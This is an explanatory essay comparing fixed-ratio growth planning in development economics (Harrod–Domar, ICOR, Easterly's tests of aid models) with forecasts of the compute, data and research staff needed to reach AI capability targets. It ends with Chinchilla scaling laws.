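# Forecasting the Compute, Data and Labour Needed to Reach AI Capability Targets with Fixed-Ratio Models

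## How a growth target is turned into a compute and data requirement

A fixed-coefficient model of production assumes that each unit of output needs a constant amount of each input, and that no input can replace another. The model appeals to planners because, once they know the ratio of each input to output, they can calculate the inputs needed to meet any output target. Economists used this method for decades to plan investment and foreign aid for poor countries. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar calculation, starting with a level of capability they expect or want and estimating the computing power, training data and research staff needed to reach it.

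The two calculations look alike on paper. They often hold different things constant, however, and the difference can change a requirement many times over.

### The Harrod–Domar rule

The older calculation is named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who published separately in 1939 and 1946. Domar's article was about recessions in the United States and did not discuss poor countries, as the World Bank economist William Easterly points out in *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999). Development economists adopted the idea anyway. Arthur Lewis supplied a justification in 1954, arguing that only capital limits output where the countryside has workers to spare.

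Suppose a country needs 3 dollars of capital (machines, buildings, roads) for every dollar of goods and services that it produces in a year. To produce one dollar more next year it must add 3 dollars of capital, and adding capital is what investment means. Dividing both amounts by gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total yearly output, gives the rule:

investment share of GDP = growth rate of GDP × ICOR

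The incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) is 3 in this example. Planners estimate it by dividing a country's past investment, as a share of GDP, by its growth rate over the same period. A country that invested 20 percent of its GDP and grew by 5 percent a year had an ICOR of 4, so planners would assume that each percentage point of future growth requires investing 4 percent of GDP.

For Uganda in 1996, World Bank economists worked with a growth target of 7 percent and an ICOR of 3. Multiplying the two gives a required investment of 21 percent of GDP. If Ugandans save, say, 9 percent of GDP and private investors bring in another 2 percent, 10 percent of GDP is missing. Planners called this the "financing gap" and looked to foreign aid to fill it.

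The investment needed to meet a growth target depends heavily on the ICOR, as estimates for Vietnam show. In 1996 a study for Sweden's aid agency applied an ICOR of 3 and concluded that Vietnam would need to invest around 30 percent of GDP to grow by 9 to 10 percent a year. *Higher growth target set in the national interest* (Phan, 2026) reports that the Communist Party Congress has set targets for 2026 to 2030 of at least 10 percent growth and investment of about 40 percent of GDP, which together imply an ICOR of 4. But VnEconomy (2026) gives Vietnam's actual ICOR for 2016 to 2021, which included two pandemic years, as 9.1. At that ratio, 10 percent growth would require investment of 91 percent of GDP. In Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam targets double-digit growth in 2026 with massive investment push*, Dau Anh Tuan of the national chamber of commerce cites a post-pandemic average of 5.85,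 which would require 58.5 percent. He puts the investment needed at over 47 percent, which fits an ICOR of 4.7 rather than 5.85.

### Inputs and outputs in AI

An AI planner has no GDP to aim at and no single stock of capital, so both sides of the ratio need defining.

Compute is computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations in the training run of a released model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that do not produce the released model, and inference compute goes into running a model once it is trained. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development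 (R&D) in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3 and 22.6 percent. A requirement that covers only training compute would therefore leave out most of these companies' spending on R&D compute. It would also leave out inference, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with R&D taking the other half.

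The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time, as researchers find better algorithms and better data. Algorithmic progress is the yearly rate of that fall. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year, which lets forecasters compare training runs from different years.

To convert a requirement in effective compute into physical compute, a planner divides it by the expected gain in efficiency, and the estimate of that gain can affect the result more than any other input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose a target takes 100 times today's effective compute and the deadline is two years away. If efficiency doubles each year, the developer needs 25 times today's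 training compute. At tenfold a year it needs the same amount as today, and at fiftyfold it needs one twenty-fifth. The division also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, which Epoch AI warns may be false.

On the output side, one of the two measures of capability that recur in AI forecasts is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the time the people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task,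 not how long the agent works on it, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

A target stated in hours also needs a domain and a margin of error. METR (2026) reports that the error on a time horizon has historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and a more capable model should score higher. Fitting the index uses no information about compute, so any link between ECI and compute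 is an empirical finding.

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a target of "10 percent more ECI" has no meaning, and planners have to state targets in points. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index appeared.

### The same calculation for AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the AI version in a very plain form:

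future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

The fraction is the coefficient. It plays the part of the ICOR turned upside down, since it gives output growth per unit of input growth. A planner who starts from a target solves for the other side:

required compute growth = target horizon growth ÷ coefficient

Compute here includes training and experiments but not inference. Growth is measured in logarithms, so every doubling counts the same wherever it starts. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of the time horizon takes one doubling of compute, while with a coefficient of 0.5 it takes two, a fourfold increase. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which puts the coefficient near 1, though Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence that the two growth rates are proportional decisive.

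Forecasters calculate a full list of requirements by applying several ratios in sequence, and the data requirement comes from one of the later ratios. Training compute is proportional to the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant (the best-known figure is 20), parameters and tokens must both grow as the square root of compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* expresses the same relationship in growth rates, with data needs growing at about half the rate of compute.

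The table takes a hypothetical target through each step of the chain. The target is for the time horizon to double three times, an eightfold increase, within two years. The last row uses the trend reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year.

| Input | What the planner holds constant | Increase at a coefficient of 1 | Increase at a coefficient of 0.5 |
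|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | The coefficient | 8× | 64× |
| Training compute | Its share of R&D compute | 8× | 64× |
| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 2.8× | 8× |
| Research staff | Compute per researcher | 8× | 64× |
| Yearly spending on R&D compute | The trend in chip prices | 3.6× | 29× |

Halving the coefficient squares the compute requirement. A seemingly modest error in the coefficient therefore causes a large error in the compute budget, and the budget error grows as the target becomes more ambitious.

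The table has no row for algorithmic progress because a coefficient estimated from past growth already includes the effect of better algorithms in those years. A forecaster who also lowers the requirement to account for better algorithms counts the same progress twice.

### Three meanings of "constant"

Discussions of AI requirements run together three assumptions that are logically separate.

A fixed ratio can mean a constant mix of inputs, such as tokens per parameter or compute per researcher. These ratios don't measure how much output the inputs will yield. A laboratory could increase both its chips and its staff eightfold and still make less progress per researcher-year than before. Holding one ratio constant can also force another to change. In the first column of increases above, tokens per parameter stay the same while compute per token rises 2.8-fold.

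Another assumption is that each unit of output requires the same amount of input, so the hundredth unit takes as much as the first. This assumption underlies the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) and defines the fixed-coefficient model in the strict sense.

The third is a constant elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.5, one percent more compute raises output by about half a percent, at any scale. The next table compares this model with a fixed ratio, starting both from 10 units of input for one unit of output.

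| Output | Input at a fixed ratio | Input at an elasticity of 0.5 | Input per unit of output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 640 | 80 |

Under the fixed ratio, each unit of output requires 10 units of input in every row. Under the constant elasticity, each doubling of output quadruples total input, so the input per unit of output doubles. Going from 8 units of output to 9 takes 10 more units of input in the first case and 170 more in the second. The two models coincide only when the elasticity is exactly 1, where input and output rise in proportion.

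AI forecasters seldom call their models "fixed-coefficient", and most of the models assume a constant elasticity. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon is a power function of effective compute, which means that its elasticity with respect to effective compute is constant. If 5 ECI points always match one doubling of the time horizon, a forecast of a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute also implies a constant elasticity. Like the Harrod–Domar rule, these forecasts use a single number, estimated once, to convert a target into a requirement.

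### Who makes the calculation, and what to ask of it

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) long used the older rule more than anyone else. Easterly, who rejected the rule after testing it on country data, reports that over 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists used some variant of it in the 1990s. He also reports that the IMF taught officials to calculate investment needs as the "target growth rate times the ICOR". Governments such as Vietnam's still set investment targets alongside growth targets.

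In AI, independent forecasters publish most of the explicit calculations, and the laboratories supply some of the numbers. OpenAI has projected its own spending on compute up to 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues put that projection into their formula, with their own coefficient, to estimate the time horizons that spending would achieve. Large sums depend on such judgements. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

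Any estimate of this type is easier to judge if the reader knows whether the ratio was measured or assumed, whether it describes an average or a marginal effect, whether the inputs can replace one another, and whether the ratio changes over time.

Forecasting models often combine measured and assumed numbers. In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. It compared the effective FLOP required with the yearly supply, calculated as spending times FLOP per dollar times algorithmic progress. The forecast drew on past trends to project spending and chip performance. The requirement depended partly on a "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical one to tell a machine's writing from an expert's. Epoch AI took this factor from a poll of its own staff, which gave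 a median of 53 and a 15th to 85th percentile range of about 10 to 290. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of fast AI progress, also uses assumed numbers. It projects how the leading company will divide its compute, including 35 percent for research experiments, 20 percent for synthetic training data and 5 to 10 percent for running its AI researchers. These shares could not have been measured because the company does not yet exist in that form.

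An average effect is total output growth divided by total input growth over some period, whatever else changed at the same time, while a marginal effect is what one more unit of a single input adds. The coefficient in the Whitfill formula is an average effect because it combines two channels: a larger training run makes a better model directly, and more experiments lead to better algorithms. If the coefficient is 1 and the two channels contribute equally, the elasticity with respect to training compute alone is 0.5. A laboratory that made its final training run eight times larger and left its research unchanged would then get a time horizon 2.8 times as long, not the eight times it would expect if it mistook the coefficient for a marginal effect.

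The effect of a shortage depends on whether inputs can replace one another. In a strict fixed-coefficient model they cannot, so the scarcest input sets the limit and any surplus of the others is wasted. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR names compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research and expects progress to speed up if AI systems can take over from human research engineers. Data may be replaceable too, since developers can use compute to generate synthetic text, an option Epoch AI raised in 2023. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model because they assume that experimental compute is the bottleneck. They show that adding researchers yields the same formula as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates. If compute grows much faster than staff, this result no longer justifies leaving labour out of the forecast.

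The ratio of gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to growth in compute has drifted. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These rates imply gains of about 20 and 8.6 points, respectively, per tenfold increase in compute. A planner who wants 10 more points would therefore ask for about 3 times the training compute using the first ratio and about 15 times using the second. Neither ratio isolates the effect of compute, because algorithms and data were also improving.

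## What growth theory and aid planning show about constant ratios

Economists studied constant ratios long before anyone used them to forecast AI. Growth theorists have worked out when inputs and output stay in proportion. Aid agencies planned for decades as if the two were always in proportion, and left a record that other economists could check.

### How easily one input replaces another

A strict fixed-coefficient model does not let one input replace another, an assumption most economists find hard to accept. Easterly, in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?*, illustrates such substitution with road building. Crews in Ethiopia, where labour is plentiful, break up rocks with picks, while New York, where labour is scarce, builds roads with heavy equipment and far fewer workers.

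The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one input can replace another. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs associated with a one percent change in the rate at which one can replace the other. A firm that minimises its costs matches that rate to relative prices, so σ also measures how much the firm's input ratio responds to a change in those prices. If researchers' pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will use about 5 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 0.5, and the same amount per researcher if σ is 0.

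The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function is a formula for output in which σ can take any value from zero upwards. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. With compute and labour as the inputs and equal weight on each, it reads:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

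The formula averages the two inputs, and σ determines the type of average. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller input, which is the fixed-coefficient model. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, 2 × compute × labour ÷ (compute + labour). At σ = 1, it is the square root of compute times labour. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case, a constant-elasticity model with an elasticity of 0.5 for each input. As σ rises further, output approaches the ordinary average, in which a unit of compute replaces a unit of labour one for one.

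Suppose a laboratory initially produces one unit of research output from one unit of compute and one of labour. Its managers want more output but cannot hire anyone. The table shows the total compute they need.

| σ | Compute for 10% more output | Compute for 50% more output | Compute for double the output | Upper limit on output with labour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount suffices | No amount suffices | No amount suffices | 1 |
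| 0.5 | 1.22 | 3 | No amount suffices | 2 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 4 | None |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 3.34 | None |

At σ = 0.5, reaching the target of 50 percent more output takes 3 units of compute, since 2 × 3 × 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 1.5. Adding compute alone can never double output, which approaches 2 but does not reach it. One percent more compute adds about 0.5 percent to output at the start, but only about 0.25 percent once the laboratory has 3 units.

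The limit is very sensitive to σ, rising from 1.26 at σ = 0.25 to 16 at σ = 0.8. Below a σ of about 0.37, even the 50 percent target is out of reach. Growiec and Muck call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1, and consider the distinction crucial for long-run growth. Growth can continue on one input alone if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the input that stays fixed eventually stops it. At σ = 2, a laboratory that already has a vast amount of compute gains about one unit of output for every 4 units of compute it adds, so the ratio of added compute to added output is again nearly constant. Estimates of σ for AI laboratories fall on both sides of 1.

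The compute required for a 10 percent increase in output hardly depends on σ, unless σ is close to zero. If the laboratory increases compute and labour together by 50 percent, output rises by 50 percent at every σ in the table. So a laboratory that has always expanded its chips and its staff at the same pace will have a steady ratio of compute to output, whatever its σ. Its managers cannot learn from its past records how much compute they would need if hiring stopped.

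### Why a steady ratio may not be a causal one

The same difficulty arises for whole economies. Boianovsky (2015), in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, describes how development economists in the 1950s pointed to American data in which the ratio of capital to output had stayed roughly constant for decades. A United Nations group in 1960 thought that a ratio of about 3 was among the most useful and stable numbers for planners. The economist William Fellner had already argued that the American ratio was steady because technical progress had offset the diminishing gains in output from adding more capital per worker. If he was right, the two effects happened to balance, and the ratio would not stay steady if a government raised investment alone.

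In Robert Solow's growth model, extra capital has diminishing returns, and technology improves at a rate that investment does not affect. In the long run the economy reaches a steady state, in which capital and output grow at the same rate. That rate is the growth rate of the workforce plus the rate at which better technology raises each worker's productivity. Easterly shows that the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) is constant in this steady state.

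Suppose a country's workforce grows by 2 percent a year, its technology adds another 2 percent, and its machines never wear out. It invests 16 percent of GDP and its economy grows by 4 percent a year, so its incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) is 4. A planner who wants 6 percent growth multiplies 6 by 4 and recommends investing 24 percent of GDP.

In the first year of the plan, capital grows by 6 percent instead of 4. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is one third, the two extra points of capital growth add two thirds of a point to output growth, so the economy grows by 4.7 percent, not 6. As the capital stock gets larger, the same investment share adds proportionally less to it each year, and growth falls back to 4 percent. The ICOR rises to 5.1 in the first year and eventually settles at 6. GDP ends up about 22 percent higher than it would have been, but its growth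 rate does not rise permanently.

A planner could not tell this from the country's history, because the ICOR was 4 in every year before the plan began, as the Harrod–Domar rule requires.

In Solow's model, the ICOR also fails as a measure of how well a country invests, although planners use it that way and take a low number to mean good projects. If the workforce in the example stopped growing, growth would fall to 2 percent and the ICOR would rise to 8, even though no project had got worse.

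In more recent models of endogenous growth, the growth rate depends on investment in skills, new products and organisation as well as in machines. The ICOR is again constant in the steady state, because all of these investments respond together to the same conditions. If a government raises investment in machines while skills stay the same, returns diminish and the ratio changes. In Easterly's example, a tax on imported machinery leads firms to buy fewer machines and rely more on skilled workers, so the ICOR falls. A planner could mistake the lower ratio for a sign of better investment, even though the tax has made the economy less efficient.

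Some economists had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. Boianovsky reports that Domar himself thought the ICOR was more likely to be a passive result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein compared ICORs and growth rates over short periods in 18 countries and found that they moved in opposite directions. He concluded that growth determined the ICOR rather than the reverse. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, but the arithmetic also makes the ICOR a poor guide to how much a country needs to invest. Growth is the denominator of the ratio, so the ICOR falls after a good harvest even if investment has not changed.

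The same doubt applies to the coefficient of about 1 that Whitfill and colleagues took from OpenAI's record, because researchers, data and algorithms could all have improved alongside compute.

### Jones's equation for the production of ideas

Solow's model takes technical progress as given, which makes it a poor description of an industry whose main business is research. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 in which research produces the progress. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute) and R for research input, the equation is:

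growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when a laboratory adds research input, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or queue for the same chips. β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises.

The steady state follows in two steps. When R grows, the right-hand side rises at λ times the growth rate of R. When A grows, the right-hand side falls at β times the growth rate of A. In a steady state the growth rate of A is constant, so these two effects must cancel:

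λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

Algorithmic efficiency, A, therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. If A grows faster than this, the rising difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the growth in research input, and progress slows. If A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. With λ = 0.6, β = 1.2 and research input growing at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 15 percent a year. A forecaster who divided the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input would find a steady ratio of 0.5.

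If the laboratory doubles its research input overnight and then returns to 30 percent growth, efficiency growth jumps from 15 percent a year to about 23 percent, since 2 to the power 0.6 is 1.52. The growth rate then declines, losing half of the increase in a little under three years. It eventually returns to 15 percent a year, with efficiency 41 percent above its old path.

With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the historical trend would look the same and efficiency would still end up 41 percent higher, because λ/β is still 0.5. But growth would initially rise less, to 18.5 percent a year, and the extra growth would take more than six years to fall by half. A planner with a deadline therefore needs both λ and β, but only their ratio can be estimated from past trends.

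The model also implies that progress fades gradually when research input stops growing. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2, efficiency growth would take about five and a half years to fall from 15 to 7.5 percent a year. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 0.5 to zero growth in research input would wrongly predict that progress would stop at once.

A constant ratio thus describes long-run growth better in Jones's model than in Solow's. A higher investment share has no lasting effect on growth in Solow's model, whereas in Jones's, permanently faster growth in research input makes efficiency grow permanently faster, in proportion. The ratio of 0.5 is this long-run effect, and the forecaster's mistake is to apply it to the next year or two.

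Even the long-run result depends on what goes into research input, R, which combines researchers and experimental compute through the CES formula. If σ is 0.5, the two start in equal amounts, and the laboratory adds only compute, R can at most double. Efficiency can then rise no more than 41 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed. The steady state also requires β to be positive and research input to grow at a rate set from outside, but the second condition fails in models where AI systems do the research.

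### How Domar's model became a planning tool

In 1946 Domar asked how an industrial economy could avoid idle factories. Investment adds to spending when firms buy machines, and adds to the economy's capacity from then on. If spending grows more slowly than capacity, machines stand unused. Domar's formula gives the growth rate that would keep them busy, but the economy may not achieve it. Boianovsky notes that extra saving is generally a "curse" in this model, because people who save more spend less.

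Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, was apparently the first to use the formula for development planning, in 1952. In his version, growth in income per head equals the saving rate times the output from each unit of new capital, minus population growth. A planner who assumed any three of these numbers could calculate the fourth. If the target is 2 percent growth per head, population grows by 2 percent, and each dollar of new capital yields 25 cents of output a year, the country must save 16 percent of its income. Singer treated saving as the means of growth, whereas Domar had worried that it could leave too little spending.

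United Nations economists in Latin America then added a second constraint. Countries there imported much of their machinery, so they could not turn savings into factories unless their exports earned enough foreign currency to pay for the machines. Chenery, one of the four economists behind the CES function, combined the two constraints with Alan Strout in 1966. In their two-gap model, a shortage of either savings or foreign currency limits growth, depending on which is binding at the time, and foreign aid fills that gap. Chenery and Strout also allowed for the supply of skilled workers to limit growth.

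Solow had by then interpreted the Harrod–Domar model's production assumption more strictly, taking output to be the smaller of two quantities, one proportional to capital and the other to labour. This is the CES function at σ = 0. Chenery had helped to formulate the general CES function five years before he and Strout published a planning model with a constant capital-output ratio.

*Ghost of 0.7%* (Clemens and Moss, 2005) traces how the numbers were used in aid policy. Chenery and Strout found a median capital-output ratio of 3.52 in their sample of countries, with most ratios roughly between 3 and 4. Using their model, they estimated that developing countries needed 7.4 billion dollars of foreign capital in 1962 and would need 10 to 17 billion by 1970. Around 10 billion happened to equal 1 percent of the rich countries' income, a target that the United Nations had already adopted on political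 grounds. Officials later derived from it the goal of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

A range of 3 to 4 for the ratio leaves the aid requirement very uncertain. The financing gap is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either becomes a big error in the gap. Clemens and Moss repeated the calculation for the poorest countries in 1963, with a growth target of 6 percent. Raising the ratio from 3 to 4 more than doubles the need for foreign capital, from 0.40 to 0.88 percent of rich countries' GDP.

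Clemens and Moss also applied the method to 2003, with a ratio of 3.5 and the same growth target. By then poor countries saved more and rich countries were much richer, so the poorest countries' need came to 0.03 percent of rich countries' GDP. For developing countries as a whole, the need was negative. Clemens and Moss do not propose these as the right amounts of aid. They then ran the model in the other direction and found that aid worth 0.7 percent of rich countries' GDP, all sent to the poorest countries, should make their economies grow by about 11 percent a year. None of the 154 low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's data had averaged that much between 1980 and 2003. China came closest, with 9.5 percent.

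Chenery became chief economic adviser to the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, and in 1971 the Bank's economists put his version of the model on a computer. Chenery and Strout had been vague about how long investment takes to raise output, but in the computer version the lag was one year.

### Easterly's tests

Easterly tested the model as the World Bank and the IMF used it, over periods of one to a few years. The model predicts that an extra dollar of aid will raise investment by at least a dollar, since donors also pressed governments to save more, and that growth will follow investment in a fixed proportion.

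Easterly tested the link from aid to investment in 88 countries that received aid between 1965 and 1995. For each country, he estimated how investment moved with aid, both measured as shares of GDP. The relationship was statistically significant and at least one for one in only 6 countries. Two of those were Hong Kong and China, which received almost no aid relative to the size of their economies. Investment tended to be lower when aid was higher in 53 countries, and this negative relationship was significant in 36 of them.

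Easterly claims only that aid and investment did not move together in the way the model's users expected. He acknowledges that these results do not show that aid reduces investment, because donors often send more aid after a drought or another disaster, which itself reduces investment.

He tested the link from investment to growth in 138 countries between 1950 and 1992. The typical country had 36 yearly observations, and he compared growth in each year with investment in the year before. A country passed if it met three conditions. The relationship had to be positive and significant. The fitted line had to pass through zero, because under a proportional rule a country that invests nothing does not grow. And the implied ICOR had to lie between 2 and 5, the range that planners used. Four countries or territories passed: Israel, Liberia, Tunisia and the French territory of Réunion. (Easterly's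 later article gives this result as 4 of 88, but the original table covers 138.)

The conditions are strict, but relaxing them lets only a few more countries pass. Without the limits on the ICOR, 7 of the 138 pass. If the line also need not pass through zero, 11 pass, while 10 show a significant relationship in the wrong direction. Yearly growth in a poor country depends heavily on weather and export prices, so a test with 36 observations could easily miss a real but modest effect of investment. But a planner who expects this year's investment to deliver next year's growth target needs an effect large enough to stand out from those disturbances.

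Tunisia was the only country to pass both tests. Easterly thinks this one success probably happened by chance, because the sample included so many countries.

He then combined the two predictions to calculate the income each country would have reached if all its aid had gone into investment and every 3.5 dollars of investment had added a dollar to yearly output. Easterly reports that Zambia would have had an income of about 20,000 dollars per person by the early 1990s. Its actual income was under 500 dollars, lower than in 1960. Clemens and Moss, citing a 2001 book by Easterly, give the actual figure as about 600 dollars, which makes the prediction about 33 times the actual income.

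Zambia is one of the worst cases, because it began with a high investment rate and then received a lot of aid. The 33-fold error also built up over three decades, which means the model overestimated growth by around 12 percentage points a year. But the model did badly across the whole group of aid recipients, where the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative. It predicted great success for Chad, Guinea-Bissau and Jamaica, and failed to predict the success of Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

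### "Necessary but not sufficient"

By the 1980s most academic economists believed that prices and policies mattered more for growth than the quantity of investment. Economists at the aid agencies who still used the model answered that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient. On this view, a government can use the model to calculate how much investment it needs, and policy reform ensures that the investment produces growth. A country that invests heavily and fails to grow, as Zambia did at first, is therefore not evidence against the model.

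The argument can still be tested by looking at countries that grew fast. If investment is necessary, they must have invested the required amount beforehand. Easterly collected episodes of growth of at least 7 percent, a target that aid agencies often set.

| Assumed ICOR | Investment required for 7% growth | One-year episodes with the required investment | Four-year episodes with the required investment |
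|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% of GDP | 37% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 24.5% of GDP | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 35% of GDP | 1% | 0% |

At an ICOR of 3.5, only about one episode in ten had the required investment. Years chosen for high growth will include many lucky ones, such as recoveries from a bad harvest, so the one-year figures make investment look less important than it is. Luck should partly even out over four years, but at an ICOR of 3.5 the four-year figures are hardly higher. Easterly also found that investment had risen by the required amount in only 6 to 12 percent of four-year periods in which growth increased, depending on the ICOR.

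Another defence separates the quantity of investment from its quality and uses the ICOR to measure quality. If growth falls short, the ICOR is higher than planned, and the planner concludes that the projects were poor. But the ICOR is defined as investment divided by growth, so if it is recalculated every year, the rule fits any history perfectly. The rule has predictive value only if planners fix the ICOR in advance and it then stays constant.

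Easterly does not dispute the robust relationship between investment and growth that earlier studies found when they compared countries over long periods. His own tests cover only the short run. In his later article, he warns that the long-run relationship may partly reflect growth causing investment, since firms in a growing economy have more reason to invest.

### Why economists kept using the model

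Criticism had little effect on practice. Easterly wrote in 1997 that economists working on developing countries had used the model for more than 40 years. In August 2002 the IMF and the World Bank's fund for poor countries assumed in their analysis of Uganda's debts that the country's ICOR would stay at 3.7. World Bank economists had used an ICOR of 3 in 1996, and the higher ratio raises the investment required for any growth target by nearly a quarter.

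Easterly speculates that the model survived for four reasons. Economists could use it to estimate quickly how much aid a country needed and to justify that amount as necessary for growth, and no other model let them do this as easily. Economists who used it risked little criticism, because nearly all their colleagues used it too. An analyst who built a replacement would have done a great deal of work, mostly for the benefit of others. And academic economists earned more credit for inventing new models than for checking old ones that practitioners still relied on.

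None of these reasons concerns accuracy. An AI company that needs to justify a chip budget could find a fixed ratio convenient for much the same reasons.

### Which faults carry over to AI

Some of the model's failures were specific to aid. Donors gave money to governments, which could spend it on consumption, and a government that saved little had a larger gap and could ask for more. Money turns into inputs much more directly in AI, because a company that pays for chips normally gets them, although managers may still use them to serve customers instead of for research. AI capabilities also don't depend on rainfall or the price of copper, so yearly data on them should be less noisy than Zambia's GDP.

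The other faults apply wherever planners use a fixed ratio. A ratio estimated while several inputs grew together overstates what one of them can achieve alone. Small errors in a growth rate compound into large errors in the forecast level, and a planner who revises the ratio after every miss never finds out that the method has failed. Aid donors could not hold a country's workforce and technology constant while changing its capital, but AI developers can come close to this kind of test by varying compute and data separately across training runs and measuring what each contributes.

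## Training experiments on the ratio of data to compute

An AI developer can train hundreds of small models on the same text, varying only their size or the length of training, and measure how each change affects the result. Such experiments produced the rule of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They also show how much worse the result gets, for the same amount of compute, as a developer moves further from the rule.

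### From compute to tokens

A language model predicts the next token in a text. For each token it processes, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training it must also work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put training compute at about six operations per parameter per token:

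C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The approximation leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, such as that used to relate each token to earlier ones in a long text.

The equation alone does not give a data requirement. A budget of 10^26 FLOP could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D equals 20N, so C = 120 × N². For 10^26 FLOP, N is then about 0.9 trillion parameters and D about 18 trillion tokens. Because both grow as the square root of compute, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the data, or 58 trillion tokens.

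### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers choose between mixes of parameters and tokens by comparing the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a formula that takes its name from Chinchilla, a larger model they trained afterwards to test their conclusions:

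loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. With compute fixed, a larger model shrinks the second term but leaves fewer tokens to train on, so the third term grows. The mix is best when no small shift in either direction would reduce the loss. The best number of tokens grows as compute to the power α ÷ (α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is 0.5 and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale.

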